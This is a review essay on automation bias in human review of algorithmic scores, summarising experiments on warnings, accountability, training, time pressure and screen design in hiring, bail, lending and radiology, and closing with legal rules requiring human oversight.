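A reference helps an applicant only if the reviewer reads it. To encourage closer reading, employers and courts can warn reviewers that the software makes mistakes, hold them accountable for their decisions, train them, give them more time or choose more experienced reviewers. Researchers have tested all of these measures, but mostly on students in simulated cockpits and control rooms, and the results may not carry over to people reviewing CVs.

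### Warning people that the software makes mistakes

Kupfer and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on warnings because they logged what each participant opened in a recruitment dashboard they had built. The 93 participants, mostly students, could find the planted errors only on pages beyond the opening screen.

Everyone read a printed description of the dashboard. Chance decided what else was on the sheet:

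- For 28 participants, there was nothing more.
- For 33, the sheet explained that an algorithm had compared the applications with the job requirements. It warned that similar systems had made errors, and said it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding.
- For 32, the sheet cited Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. It said that participants had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the selection and would later answer questions about their reasoning.

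The table gives the averages for each group. The detail pages covered an applicant's education, abilities and personality, and the transcripts recorded a chatbot's conversation with the applicant.

| Average per participant | Description only | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
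| Transcript pages opened, first job | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Transcript pages opened, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

For the first job, participants with the warning opened nearly twice as many detail pages as those with only the description. The difference was fairly large (0.67 standard deviations), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than one extra page to 13. For the second job, the only significant differences were in the use of the transcripts. Participants with the warning spent 32 seconds on them, and those without it spent 15.

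The evidence for these results is somewhat weak. Kupfer and colleagues measured time, clicks and pages at three levels of the dashboard for two jobs, which makes 18 comparisons between the warning and the plain description. Four were significant, and three of those measure the same visits to the transcripts. If the warning had no effect, about one of the 18 would still be significant by chance. But 16 of the 18 comparisons showed more checking with the warning, so it probably did have some effect.

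The two exceptions were the times spent on the main overview of each applicant. For the first job, participants given the warning spent an average of 121 seconds on the overview, compared with 234 seconds for those without it. In total, the warning group spent less time beyond the opening screen on the first job (231 seconds against 310) and about the same on the second (337 against 344). The warning seems to have made people open more pages but not read for longer.

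Some of the extra checking was also of transcripts containing applicants' answers to a personality questionnaire, which were not needed to find the planted errors.

The warning did not significantly improve the selections. Every group already averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so there was little room for improvement. A small benefit would also have been hard to detect. For the first job, the number of detail pages a participant opened had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of correct choices. If opening pages caused better choices, the warning should have added about

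0.67 × 0.49 ≈ 0.33 standard deviations

or roughly a quarter of an applicant. The participants with the warning did choose 0.29 more suitable applicants for that job, but with about 30 people in each group, chance could easily produce such a difference. For the second job, they chose slightly fewer.

The experiment therefore does not establish whether more checking leads to better selections. People who care about the task could both check more and choose better, which would also produce the correlation.

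Participants who saw the warning did think they had chosen better, rating their decisions at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the group that saw only the description. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked, so part of the difference may reflect their extra checking. Employers should not take reviewers' greater confidence after a warning as a sign of fewer mistakes.

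A general warning about errors may also do little against bias, which is hard to see in any single file. In the experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, fewer than half of the participants who used biased software noticed that it favoured German applicants. Wilson and colleagues used a test of unconscious associations before the screening as a less direct reminder, and it seemed to shift choices slightly against the usual stereotypes.

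### Reminding people of their responsibility

The notice about responsibility did not significantly increase any of Kupfer and colleagues' measures of checking. Participants had taken it in, though, because they agreed more strongly than those given only the description that they had checked the ratings out of a sense of responsibility under the GDPR (3.50 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). The logs show little sign of this extra checking, so researchers who rely on reviewers' own accounts of their diligence may overestimate it.

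These results do not show that warnings work and responsibility does not. For the first job, the notice of responsibility was associated with about two extra detail pages, with a confidence interval from four fewer to eight more. That range includes the warning's estimated effect of about seven extra pages. The gap between the two groups was 4.7 pages. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, chance would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time.

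Both instructions called for checking, but only the warning gave participants a reason to expect mistakes. On the effort account, a warning makes the reviewer expect the score to be wrong more often, while responsibility makes her care more about correcting it. The result of Skitka's flight simulator study also fits the idea that people need a reason to check, since displaying "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference.

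### One score or three ratings

Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the dashboard condensed its assessment. Half of the participants saw one percentage for each applicant's overall suitability, while the other half saw separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. The researchers expected people with the single score to check less, because it gave them a ready-made answer.

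People shown the single score spent less time on the opening screen (106 seconds against 181 for the first job and 63 against 106 for the second). But they did not differ significantly from the others in their use of the deeper pages or in how many suitable applicants they chose (4.17 against 4.28 for the first job and 4.26 against 4.43 for the second).

Participants who saw a single score may have left the opening screen sooner because the score gave them too little information, or because one number takes less time to read than three ratings. Kupfer and colleagues advise employers to avoid highly condensed scores, but their results provide little support for this, since participants with one score checked about as much as the others and chose about as well.

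### Answering for a result or for a method

Earlier experiments on accountability had produced more encouraging results. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students in a flight simulator made fewer omission and commission errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues had expected a similar effect.

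The two experiments may have tested different things. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis (Wilkins, 2019), describes responsibility as an obligation set in advance, and accountability as being ready to explain one's actions to someone else. For example, a recruiter is responsible for choosing a qualified candidate, and she is also accountable if her manager may ask her to explain the choice.

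Psychologists also distinguish accountability for the outcome from accountability for the process. A manager holds a recruiter accountable for the outcome if he judges her by how her hires turn out, and for the process if he asks which evidence she considered and why. Most researchers have favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that outcome accountability made people's thinking less complex, and Brtek and Motowidlo found in 2002 that it made them less attentive. The usual explanation is that worrying about the result leaves people with less attention for the task.

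The distinction between process and outcome accountability may matter in general, but it does not explain why responsibility had no effect in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, as they suggest it could, when accountability helped in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's. The results are the reverse of what that explanation would predict. Kupfer and colleagues' participants expected questions about their reasoning, which is process accountability, and did not improve. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's students did improve, although they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, which is closer to outcome accountability.

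A likelier explanation is the effort that checking took. Students in Skitka's simulator could check an instruction at a glance, while participants in Kupfer and colleagues' study had to open and read several pages for each applicant. A little extra pressure could be enough to make people glance at an instruction but not to make them read for several minutes.

Participants may also have felt less pressure than those in the earlier accountability experiments. According to Wilkins, those experiments had an authority figure present, whereas Kupfer and colleagues put the responsibility notice on a sheet of paper. They also point out that participants in any experiment expect to be evaluated. If so, even those given only the basic description may have felt accountable.

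Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures: the number of resources they shared, their own score and the partner's score. They did not differ in how ready they felt to justify their decisions or in how demanding they found the game. The result is hard to interpret because people who think nobody is recording their results may stop trying for reasons largely unrelated to accountability.

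Accountability may help most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes identifying targets, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. If accountability works by making people put more effort into checking the aid, it should help most when there are many errors to find.

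The evidence from professional pilots is less clear, because Mosier and colleagues found fewer errors only among pilots who already felt accountable. Feeling accountable may have made them check more. Careful pilots may also both check more and feel more accountable, in which case an employer could not get the same benefit by announcing a new policy.

### Who will hear the explanation

The effects of accountability also depend on its timing and audience. According to Wilkins's summary of a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know the audience. In Lerner and Tetlock's account, the important condition is not knowing what the audience thinks.

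Some of the older experiments behind this research studied judgments about people made without an algorithm. Tetlock found in 1983 that people who expected to justify their judgments gave less weight to the first information they received. This could matter for a reviewer who sees the score before anything else. In 1985 he found that accountability also reduced the tendency to explain a person's behaviour by their character while overlooking their circumstances. A caseworker makes this mistake if she blames a missed appointment on carelessness when the parent had no transport.

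In another of Tetlock's experiments, participants who expected to defend an opinion to someone with a different position either thought about the issue in a more complex way or changed their position. A recruiter who knows that her manager trusts the software might therefore prepare for his questions by agreeing with its grade without reading the CV, and he would see no need to ask for an explanation.

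Wilkins notes that people at work usually know something about their audience. A manager could reduce the problem by asking about a random sample of decisions, including those that agree with the score. If the manager asks only about overrides, reviewers can avoid questions by never overriding the score. The Colombian loan committees seem to have worked harder when they knew the score would appear beside their decision, but their bank did not reward them for matching it.

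### Passing responsibility to the software

A score can also make a reviewer feel less responsible. Cummings made an early version of this argument in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), which describes military decision aids as a possible "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their actions. Skitka's simulator study offers some support, since students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions.

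The amount of autonomy that decision software leaves people seems to affect how ethically they act and how responsible they feel. *It's not my responsibility* (Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) compared people whose software restricted their autonomy with people whose software left them more room to decide. In a study of 276 participants, those with less autonomy more often behaved unethically in ways that harmed customers and benefited the organisation. In another study, of 256 participants, those with less autonomy felt less personal responsibility for the harm and attributed it to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

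Neither study measured whether anyone read a file, and the decisions affected customers, not applicants or defendants. The results still give employers a reason to be cautious about rules that make overriding difficult. Requiring a supervisor's approval for every override may prevent careless ones, but it could also make reviewers feel that the decision is no longer theirs, which would give them less reason to look for mistakes.

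Outsiders seem to share this view of who is to blame. *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* reports experiments in which people read about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. An AI reduced the blame by about as much as a human adviser did.

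If reviewers expect this leniency, they have less to fear from accepting a bad score. They may also be more afraid to override a score, because they would take the blame alone if they were wrong. The experiments measured what observers thought but did not test whether reviewers changed their behaviour.

### Training with a tool that fails

People may take a warning more seriously after they have seen the tool fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

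All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for about half of them and worked perfectly for the rest. In the main test, it handled the first nine of 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Students who made the error | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
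|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the difference on the first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance. On the second, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from the special training.

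The training did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74 per cent of them followed it, with little difference between the groups. On the first nine faults, students had checked an average of 60 per cent of the readings needed to verify the diagnosis before starting repairs. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it.

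Even so, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to disprove it. They had the evidence but either misunderstood or discounted it, so more checking would not have helped them.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse. Students whose aid gave wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, students learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail.

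The same could happen in recruitment, although neither experiment tested it. A recruiter who has seen the software give an A to someone without the required licence may start checking every applicant graded A but still never open the applications graded D. Training would then need to include good applicants with low grades as well as bad applicants with high ones.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in a working tool and pointing them out when people overlook them. An employer could do this with invented applicants, so that no real person missed out on a job. This would also show the employer how often reviewers catch a mistake, which it can't learn from an override rate. But reviewers might learn to recognise the invented files and read only those.

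Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. If "prevent" means eliminate, this is consistent with Manzey's own experiments, in which training reduced some errors but not others.

### Time and competing work

Reviewers may not have time to read closely, even if they want to. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a problem of anchoring, in which people start from a suggested answer and do not adjust far enough away from it. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. More time should allow them to adjust further.

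Rastogi and colleagues describe a decision between two options with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

final odds = (evidence from the file)ᵅ × (evidence from the AI)ᵝ × (initial odds)ᵞ

The formula represents each kind of evidence as the probability that the reviewer would see it if the favourable answer were right, divided by the probability that she would see it if that answer were wrong. When all three exponents are 1, the formula is the ordinary rule. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1 and the file and the initial odds count for less. Confirmation bias means γ is greater than 1.

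Suppose an admissions officer starts with even odds. The file favours the applicant by 4 to 1, and the score counts against him by 3 to 1. With ordinary weights (α and β both 1), the final odds are 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, so she admits him. If β is 2, the odds fall to 4 × 1/9 = 0.44, and she rejects him. If β is 1 but she only skims the file, so that α is 0.5, the odds are 2 × 1/3 = 0.67, and she also rejects him. She gives the score too much weight in the first rejection and the file too little in the second. More time to read the file is a more obvious remedy for the second error.

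Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of time on paid workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk. With more time, participants were better able to depart from the AI's answer when they needed to. Employers should not necessarily allow more time for every case, because if the AI is usually right, reviewers could use the extra time to reject correct answers. Few offices have extra time, and Rastogi and colleagues say that judges often have less than a minute for a decision.

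In a second experiment, they therefore allocated time according to the AI's confidence. Overall performance was about the same as with the other time allocations they tried. But when participants also saw information about the AI's confidence, they were better at rejecting wrong answers that had low confidence. The method does not protect against confident mistakes. If the software misreads a CV and assigns high confidence to its finding that the applicant has a licence, the recruiter gets little time to check it.

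Besides time per case, a reviewer's workload may include answering phone calls and finishing other cases. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that such competing tasks draw attention away from checking the software, but Skitka's flight data complicate this explanation. Students with the aid checked the gauges less than the others did, but they were no better at using the joystick to keep the symbol on its target, and they found the session just as demanding. If they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have done better at keeping the symbol on target.

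None of these experiments varied the caseload of people judging applicants or defendants. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had nothing else to do and only ten applicants to compare. Even at the study's maximum of one minute per applicant, a recruiter would need six hours and 40 minutes to review 400 applications.

### What experience protects against

Kupfer and colleagues chose students partly because decision aids may be particularly useful to novices. They cite research suggesting that people with experience in personnel selection are more confident in their own decisions and rely less on a system. In medicine, a review by Goddard and colleagues found that both novices and experts were prone to automation bias, but novices more so.

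The studies of recruiters and bail judges provide less support for experience as a safeguard. Only Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters seemed more willing to override their AI, and he had too few inexperienced ones for a reliable comparison.

Even when experience makes people rely less on a score, they may not read more of the files. To test whether they do, researchers would need to log what recruiters open, as Kupfer and colleagues did, and compare recruiters with different amounts of experience on the same files.

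Long use of a reliable tool could increase complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome it. Among students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned, most overlooked the first fault the aid missed, after seeing it succeed nine times in a row. A recruiter may see hundreds of accurate grades before a serious mistake, and by then may have forgotten a warning from her first week. Kupfer and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the warning regularly, though they gave theirs only once and tested its effects within the same session.

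## How and when the score is shown

A recruiter may forget a warning from her first week, but she sees the layout of her screen with every application. The screen's designers decide whether the score appears before or after she has formed a view, whether the software gives reasons, and whether the form already contains an answer. A design that makes her less willing to follow wrong scores may also make her less willing to follow right ones, so researchers have to measure both effects.

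### Judging first and seeing the score second

A reviewer who records her own answer before the score appears cannot use the score as her starting point. Green and Chen (2019) tested this with online workers in the United States in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Each participant read 40 short profiles. One group of 1,156 estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and another group of 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default.

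Chance decided how participants saw the algorithm's score. Some saw only the profile and some saw the score beside it. Others made a forecast from the profile, then saw the score and forecast again. Green and Chen marked each forecast by subtracting its Brier penalty from 1, so a higher mark is better:

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score beside the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
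| Forecasting first: before seeing the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Forecasting first: after seeing the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who made their own forecast before seeing the score ended up slightly more accurate than people who saw the score immediately (*p* = 0.041 for defendants and 0.019 for borrowers). The gain was about the same as that from making the algorithm 1 per cent more accurate.

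More surprisingly, their first forecasts were almost as good as those of people who could see the score. Green and Chen think the participants learned from the scores on earlier profiles. Their first forecasts for borrowers improved sharply after the first profile, and those for defendants improved during the task. Expecting a score, as the Colombian loan committees did, could also have made them try harder, but that should have helped from the first profile.

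The experiment supports asking people for a first forecast to help them learn to forecast like the algorithm, but it doesn't show that this helps them catch mistakes that only the file reveals. The borrowers' profiles contained only facts that the algorithm also used, and the defendants' profiles added only race and gender, so participants had almost no extra information with which to correct the score. Across the designs, the groups that matched the score more often made better forecasts.

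Forecasting first also seemed to reduce racial bias. Participants tended to forecast above the score for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. The gap between these adjustments was 2.3 percentage points when the score appeared beside the profile and 0.6 points when participants made a forecast before seeing it.

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested the timing of a score in hiring. In each of five rounds, their 122 participants listened to six applicants introduce themselves in audio recordings of about a minute each and chose one as sales manager. One group saw the applicants ranked A, B or C before listening, another saw the ranking after making a provisional choice, and a third never saw it.

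People who saw the ranking first did not decide significantly faster. Participants across all groups averaged 353 seconds per round, close to the length of the six recordings, so most of them probably listened to nearly everything. They had no time limit and did not know how reliable the ranking was. Those who saw it first were somewhat quicker than the other groups in the last three rounds, possibly because they were starting to listen less, but the difference may be due to chance.

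The ranking did not significantly improve people's choices, partly because almost everyone picked an A applicant by the fourth round. Since the ranking was always right, the experiment cannot show whether listening first protects people from a wrong one. But people who saw the ranking after choosing were more satisfied with their decisions and gained more confidence in their ability to select staff. A wrong ranking that happened to match their choices might have reassured them just as much.

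### The cost of committing to an answer

People may hold on to a first answer even when the score is right. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI's results immediately, while others had to make a provisional diagnosis first.

People who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's rarely changed that diagnosis, and they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer overall, but they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. This is worrying because a disagreement is a good reason to look at a case again.

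Fogliato and colleagues cite psychological research on why people resist reversing a decision. People look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and they don't like to waste the effort they have put in. Kirkebøen and colleagues found that people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing had led to better results.

When a person and a score disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Suppose that answering first makes people keep their own answer more often, by an amount *d*, whichever of the two is right. Among the disagreements,

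change in correct decisions = *d* × (share where the person is right − share where the score is right)

Answering before seeing the score can help by making people keep their own answer more often, but only if they are right in more than half of the disagreements. If the score is right in 60 per cent of disagreements, keeping their own answer 10 percentage points more often lowers their accuracy in those cases by 2 percentage points. The AI in the X-ray study was more accurate than the radiologists, so keeping their own answers more often was unlikely to help them on average. Even so, the radiologists who saw its results immediately did only slightly better, because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

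The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. Perhaps the radiologists looked harder when a mistake could kill the animal, as the effort account would predict.

The study was small, and its form started with "no" selected for all 33 findings. Only about 7 per cent of the findings were present, so someone who changed nothing would have been right about 93 per cent of the time. A provisional "no" could have been either a considered diagnosis or the unchanged default. An office that requires reviewers to enter a first answer has the same problem, because they can do so without opening the file.

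Other experiments on the order of presentation have had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered before seeing it. But in an earlier experiment with a set-up similar to Green and Chen's, Fogliato and colleagues detected neither an anchoring effect nor a difference in performance.

Judging each person before seeing the score also requires the reviewer to open every file. A recruiter with 400 applications cannot do this if she uses the scores to choose which ones to read. Hiding the scores would not help if the software had already sorted the list by score, because an applicant's position would reveal the approximate score.

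### Reasons beside the score

An explanation might help a reviewer notice that the software relied on something false or irrelevant, but it might also persuade her to accept a wrong score. In the law school test experiment, Bansal and colleagues also asked people to decide whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020).

The AI was right on 65 per cent of the law school questions and 84 per cent of the reviews. Everyone who worked with it saw its answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for its answer to the law school question. Each design had about 100 participants per task.

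The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer seemed to help people when the AI was right and mislead them when it was wrong.

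Part of the reason may be that highlighting affects what people read. A participant could see a highlighted positive sentence at the start of a review, stop there and miss the negative ending. A recruiter could likewise miss the expiry date of an applicant's licence if the software highlighted his relevant experience but not the date.

An average can hide this harm. If the AI is right in a share *c* of cases, then

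change in accuracy = *c* × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − *c*) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

If an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, a gain of 2 percentage points in reviewers' accuracy on the cases it gets right cancels out a loss of 10.5 points on the cases it gets wrong. An employer who checked only overall accuracy would see no change, even though reviewers had become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

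The researchers also tried showing people arguments for the AI's second choice. In a pilot study, people who saw arguments for both choices were less inclined to follow wrong advice than those who saw only one side, but the explanations also helped them less when the AI was right. In the main study, a third design presented both sides only for the half of cases where the AI was least confident. For the reviews, that half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Replacing the AI's explanations of the reviews with ones written by a researcher made no significant difference either.

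Confidence figures help only if they are reliable. The researchers had to adjust the AI's confidence figures before displaying them because they did not match how often the AI was right. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few studies of criminal risk tools report whether people rated as having a 10 per cent risk of reoffending do reoffend about 10 per cent of the time. A judge who sees a percentage may therefore have little evidence that it matches the actual rate of reoffending.

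Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations can reduce reliance on wrong answers if they make those answers easier to check. The reviewer in the earlier example stopped reading when the score was wrong 9 per cent of the time, because her expected gain from reading was 4.5 and the effort was 5. If the explanation names the licence that the software found and links to the right line of the CV, the effort of checking might fall to 2, so she would check. But if the explanation is so persuasive that she thinks the score is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, her expected gain falls to 1.5 and she doesn't check.

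When software gives reasons for an applicant's score, a recruiter can check some of them in seconds, such as "holds a current nursing licence", but not others, such as "strong communicator". Even when a reason is easy to check, she sees only the evidence that the software used by checking it. She could confirm the licence without reading the reference that describes the applicant's mistakes at work.

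There is little evidence that explaining a score helps people judge individuals. Another group in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment saw which facts had raised or lowered each score, but their forecasts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who saw only the score. When the score was more accurate, they relied on it more for borrowers but less for defendants. In personnel selection, Cecil and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice. Explanations also made no significant difference to the police officers Selten and colleagues tested.

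### Forcing a pause

Designers can also slow people down without asking for a first answer, by showing the advice only on request or by making it load slowly so that people have time to think. Researchers call these methods, along with requiring a first answer, cognitive forcing. According to Fogliato and colleagues, cognitive forcing has improved people's performance and reduced their reliance on AI, but has also slowed their decisions.

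Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. A forced pause might therefore help an employer least with the reviewers who are most inclined to accept a score without thinking.

The radiologists who diagnosed first found the AI less useful. But Langer and colleagues' participants were more satisfied when they saw the ranking after making their own choice, perhaps because it mostly confirmed what they had decided.

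Delaying the score gives people time to read the file but doesn't make them read it. A recruiter can spend a 30-second delay answering an email, and if the score is available on request, she can ask for it as soon as she opens the application. Employers could record the time of each request to see how often reviewers look at the file first.

### How a risk score changes what counts

Seeing a risk score may lead a judge to give some of the file less weight, even if she reads all of it. When deciding on bail, she has to balance the risk of releasing a defendant against his liberty and the harm that jail would do to him and his family, but the score measures only the risk.

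In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tried to separate two effects a score can have: changing how risky a person seems, and changing how much risk matters to the decision. Their 2,140 online participants considered either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home-improvement loans. Some estimated risk and others made the decisions, in each case with or without a score. The score was a percentage with no recommended action.

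Green and Chen inferred how risky each person seemed to the decision-makers by averaging risk estimates from other participants who had seen the same profile, also with or without the score. They did not ask the decision-makers directly because the question itself would have made them think about risk.

In the bail decisions, the score seemed to make people give more weight to risk. When a defendant's perceived risk was 30 per cent, people with the score were about 6 percentage points less likely to jail him than people without it. When perceived risk was 60 per cent, they were about 9 points more likely to jail him. The score reduced the overall share of defendants jailed from 44.5 to 42.1 per cent, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, whose perceived risk was higher on average. Using simulations, Green and Chen estimate that the added weight on risk widened the racial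 gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

For loan applicants, the score lowered the average estimate of risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, but the rejection rate barely changed (22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it). In the simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9 per cent if the score had changed only the risk estimates. Green and Chen conclude that the score also made people more cautious.

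A simpler explanation is that the participants who decided on the loans mostly ignored the score. They had no bonus for accuracy, whereas those who estimated risk could earn one and so had a reason to use the score. If the deciders mostly ignored it, they would have gone on rejecting about 22 per cent of applicants, and this would have looked like greater caution in the analysis. They probably did not ignore it completely, because their decisions matched the later defaults and repayments slightly less often with the score than without it. The explanation also fits the bail decisions less well, since the score clearly changed those.

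Participants do not seem to have noticed any change in their own priorities. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. Asking reviewers what they considered would therefore be a poor way to detect this effect.

Green and Chen also describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. This suggests that professionals respond to risk scores too, but the assessment might have changed only the judges' estimates of the risk, not how much that risk mattered to them.

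### Answers filled in before the reviewer starts

For one group in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, the form had the algorithm's estimate preselected. This group was about as accurate as people who saw the same estimate beside a blank form. But they could change the answer with a click and didn't have to justify it. Some courts treat the tool's result as the presumed decision and require judges to give reasons for departing from it, which could have a much larger effect.

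The economists Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess have modelled why people might follow a recommendation even when they doubt it. In their model, a recommendation gives the decision-maker information but also makes her reluctant to choose differently, for example because she would get the blame if an override went wrong.

Suppose that a right decision is worth 100 to a reviewer and that overriding costs her 20. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, she overrides only if

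100*p* − 20 > 100(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 0.6. If she reads the file and concludes that the recommendation is 55 per cent likely to be wrong, she will follow it anyway.

McLaughlin and Spiess discuss withholding some recommendations as one remedy. This may do little harm when reviewers already ignore the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, perhaps because those scores gave them little reason to change their minds.

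Judges do not always follow a default. Besides Kentucky, Green and Chen mention courts in Illinois and California where judges often rejected a tool's recommendation to release a defendant. A judge may be more afraid of releasing someone dangerous than of departing from the tool. If so, judges would find a default of detention harder to override than a default of release.

### Showing what happened afterwards

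Feedback made people's forecasts worse in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, although it should help people learn which scores to trust. One group learned after each forecast whether the defendant had misbehaved or the borrower had defaulted. Their average mark was 0.751 for defendants, almost the same as without a score, and 0.779 for borrowers. Both were significantly worse than the marks of people who saw the score without feedback.

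After seeing the first result, participants moved their forecasts towards 0 and 100 per cent. They seem to have treated each outcome as the answer they should have given. But if 30 per cent of similar people default, a forecast of 30 per cent gets an average mark of 0.79, while a forecast of 0 averages 0.70, even though it gets a perfect mark seven times out of ten. For defendants, the share of forecasts that matched the score fell from 43 per cent on the first profile to an average of 26 per cent on the rest.

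Results for a whole group of cases, such as all of a judge's overrides, should mislead people less than single outcomes do.

### When software also summarises the file

None of these experiments gave people a language model's summary of the file. Such a summary could change the effect of judging before seeing the score. If a caseworker reads only the summary before giving her own answer, a mistake in it can mislead her. Her answer would look independent even though it relied on the same software's description of the family. Links from each statement to the original notes would make mistakes easier to check, but she would still have to search the notes to find anything the summary had left out.

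### The choices compared

In the experiments on judgments about people, researchers mostly measured overall accuracy, so they seldom separated the effect on wrong scores from the effect on right ones:

| Design choice | Following wrong scores | Following right scores | Evidence from judging people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Less among radiologists | Less among radiologists | Slightly better forecasts in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment; the hiring experiment had no wrong rankings |
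| Explaining the recommended answer | More in two of three tasks | More in the same two tasks | No reduction in the harm from wrong advice in personnel selection |
| Explaining both possible answers | Less than with one explanation, in a pilot | Less than with one explanation, in a pilot | None in these experiments |
| Forcing a pause | Less | Not clear, though overall reliance fell | None in these experiments |
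| Showing risk without a recommendation | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Risk seemed to count for more in bail decisions; the loan result is unclear |
| Filling in the score as a default | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | No significant change in lay people's accuracy |
| Showing each outcome afterwards | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Less accurate forecasts by lay people, who matched the score less often |

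## Whether a legal duty of human review secures a real examination

Many employers and agencies have a legal reason to have a person review algorithmic scores. In several countries, strict rules on automated decisions apply only when no human takes a real part in deciding. A reviewer who merely approves scores may be enough to exempt a system from those rules, but this often depends on whether the reviewer examines the files.

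*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict or attach conditions to decisions made "solely" by automated means. Read literally, these rules don't apply if a person has even a nominal role, which gives organisations an incentive to add a superficial one. Another 14 require human discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, partly to close this loophole, but Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of them.

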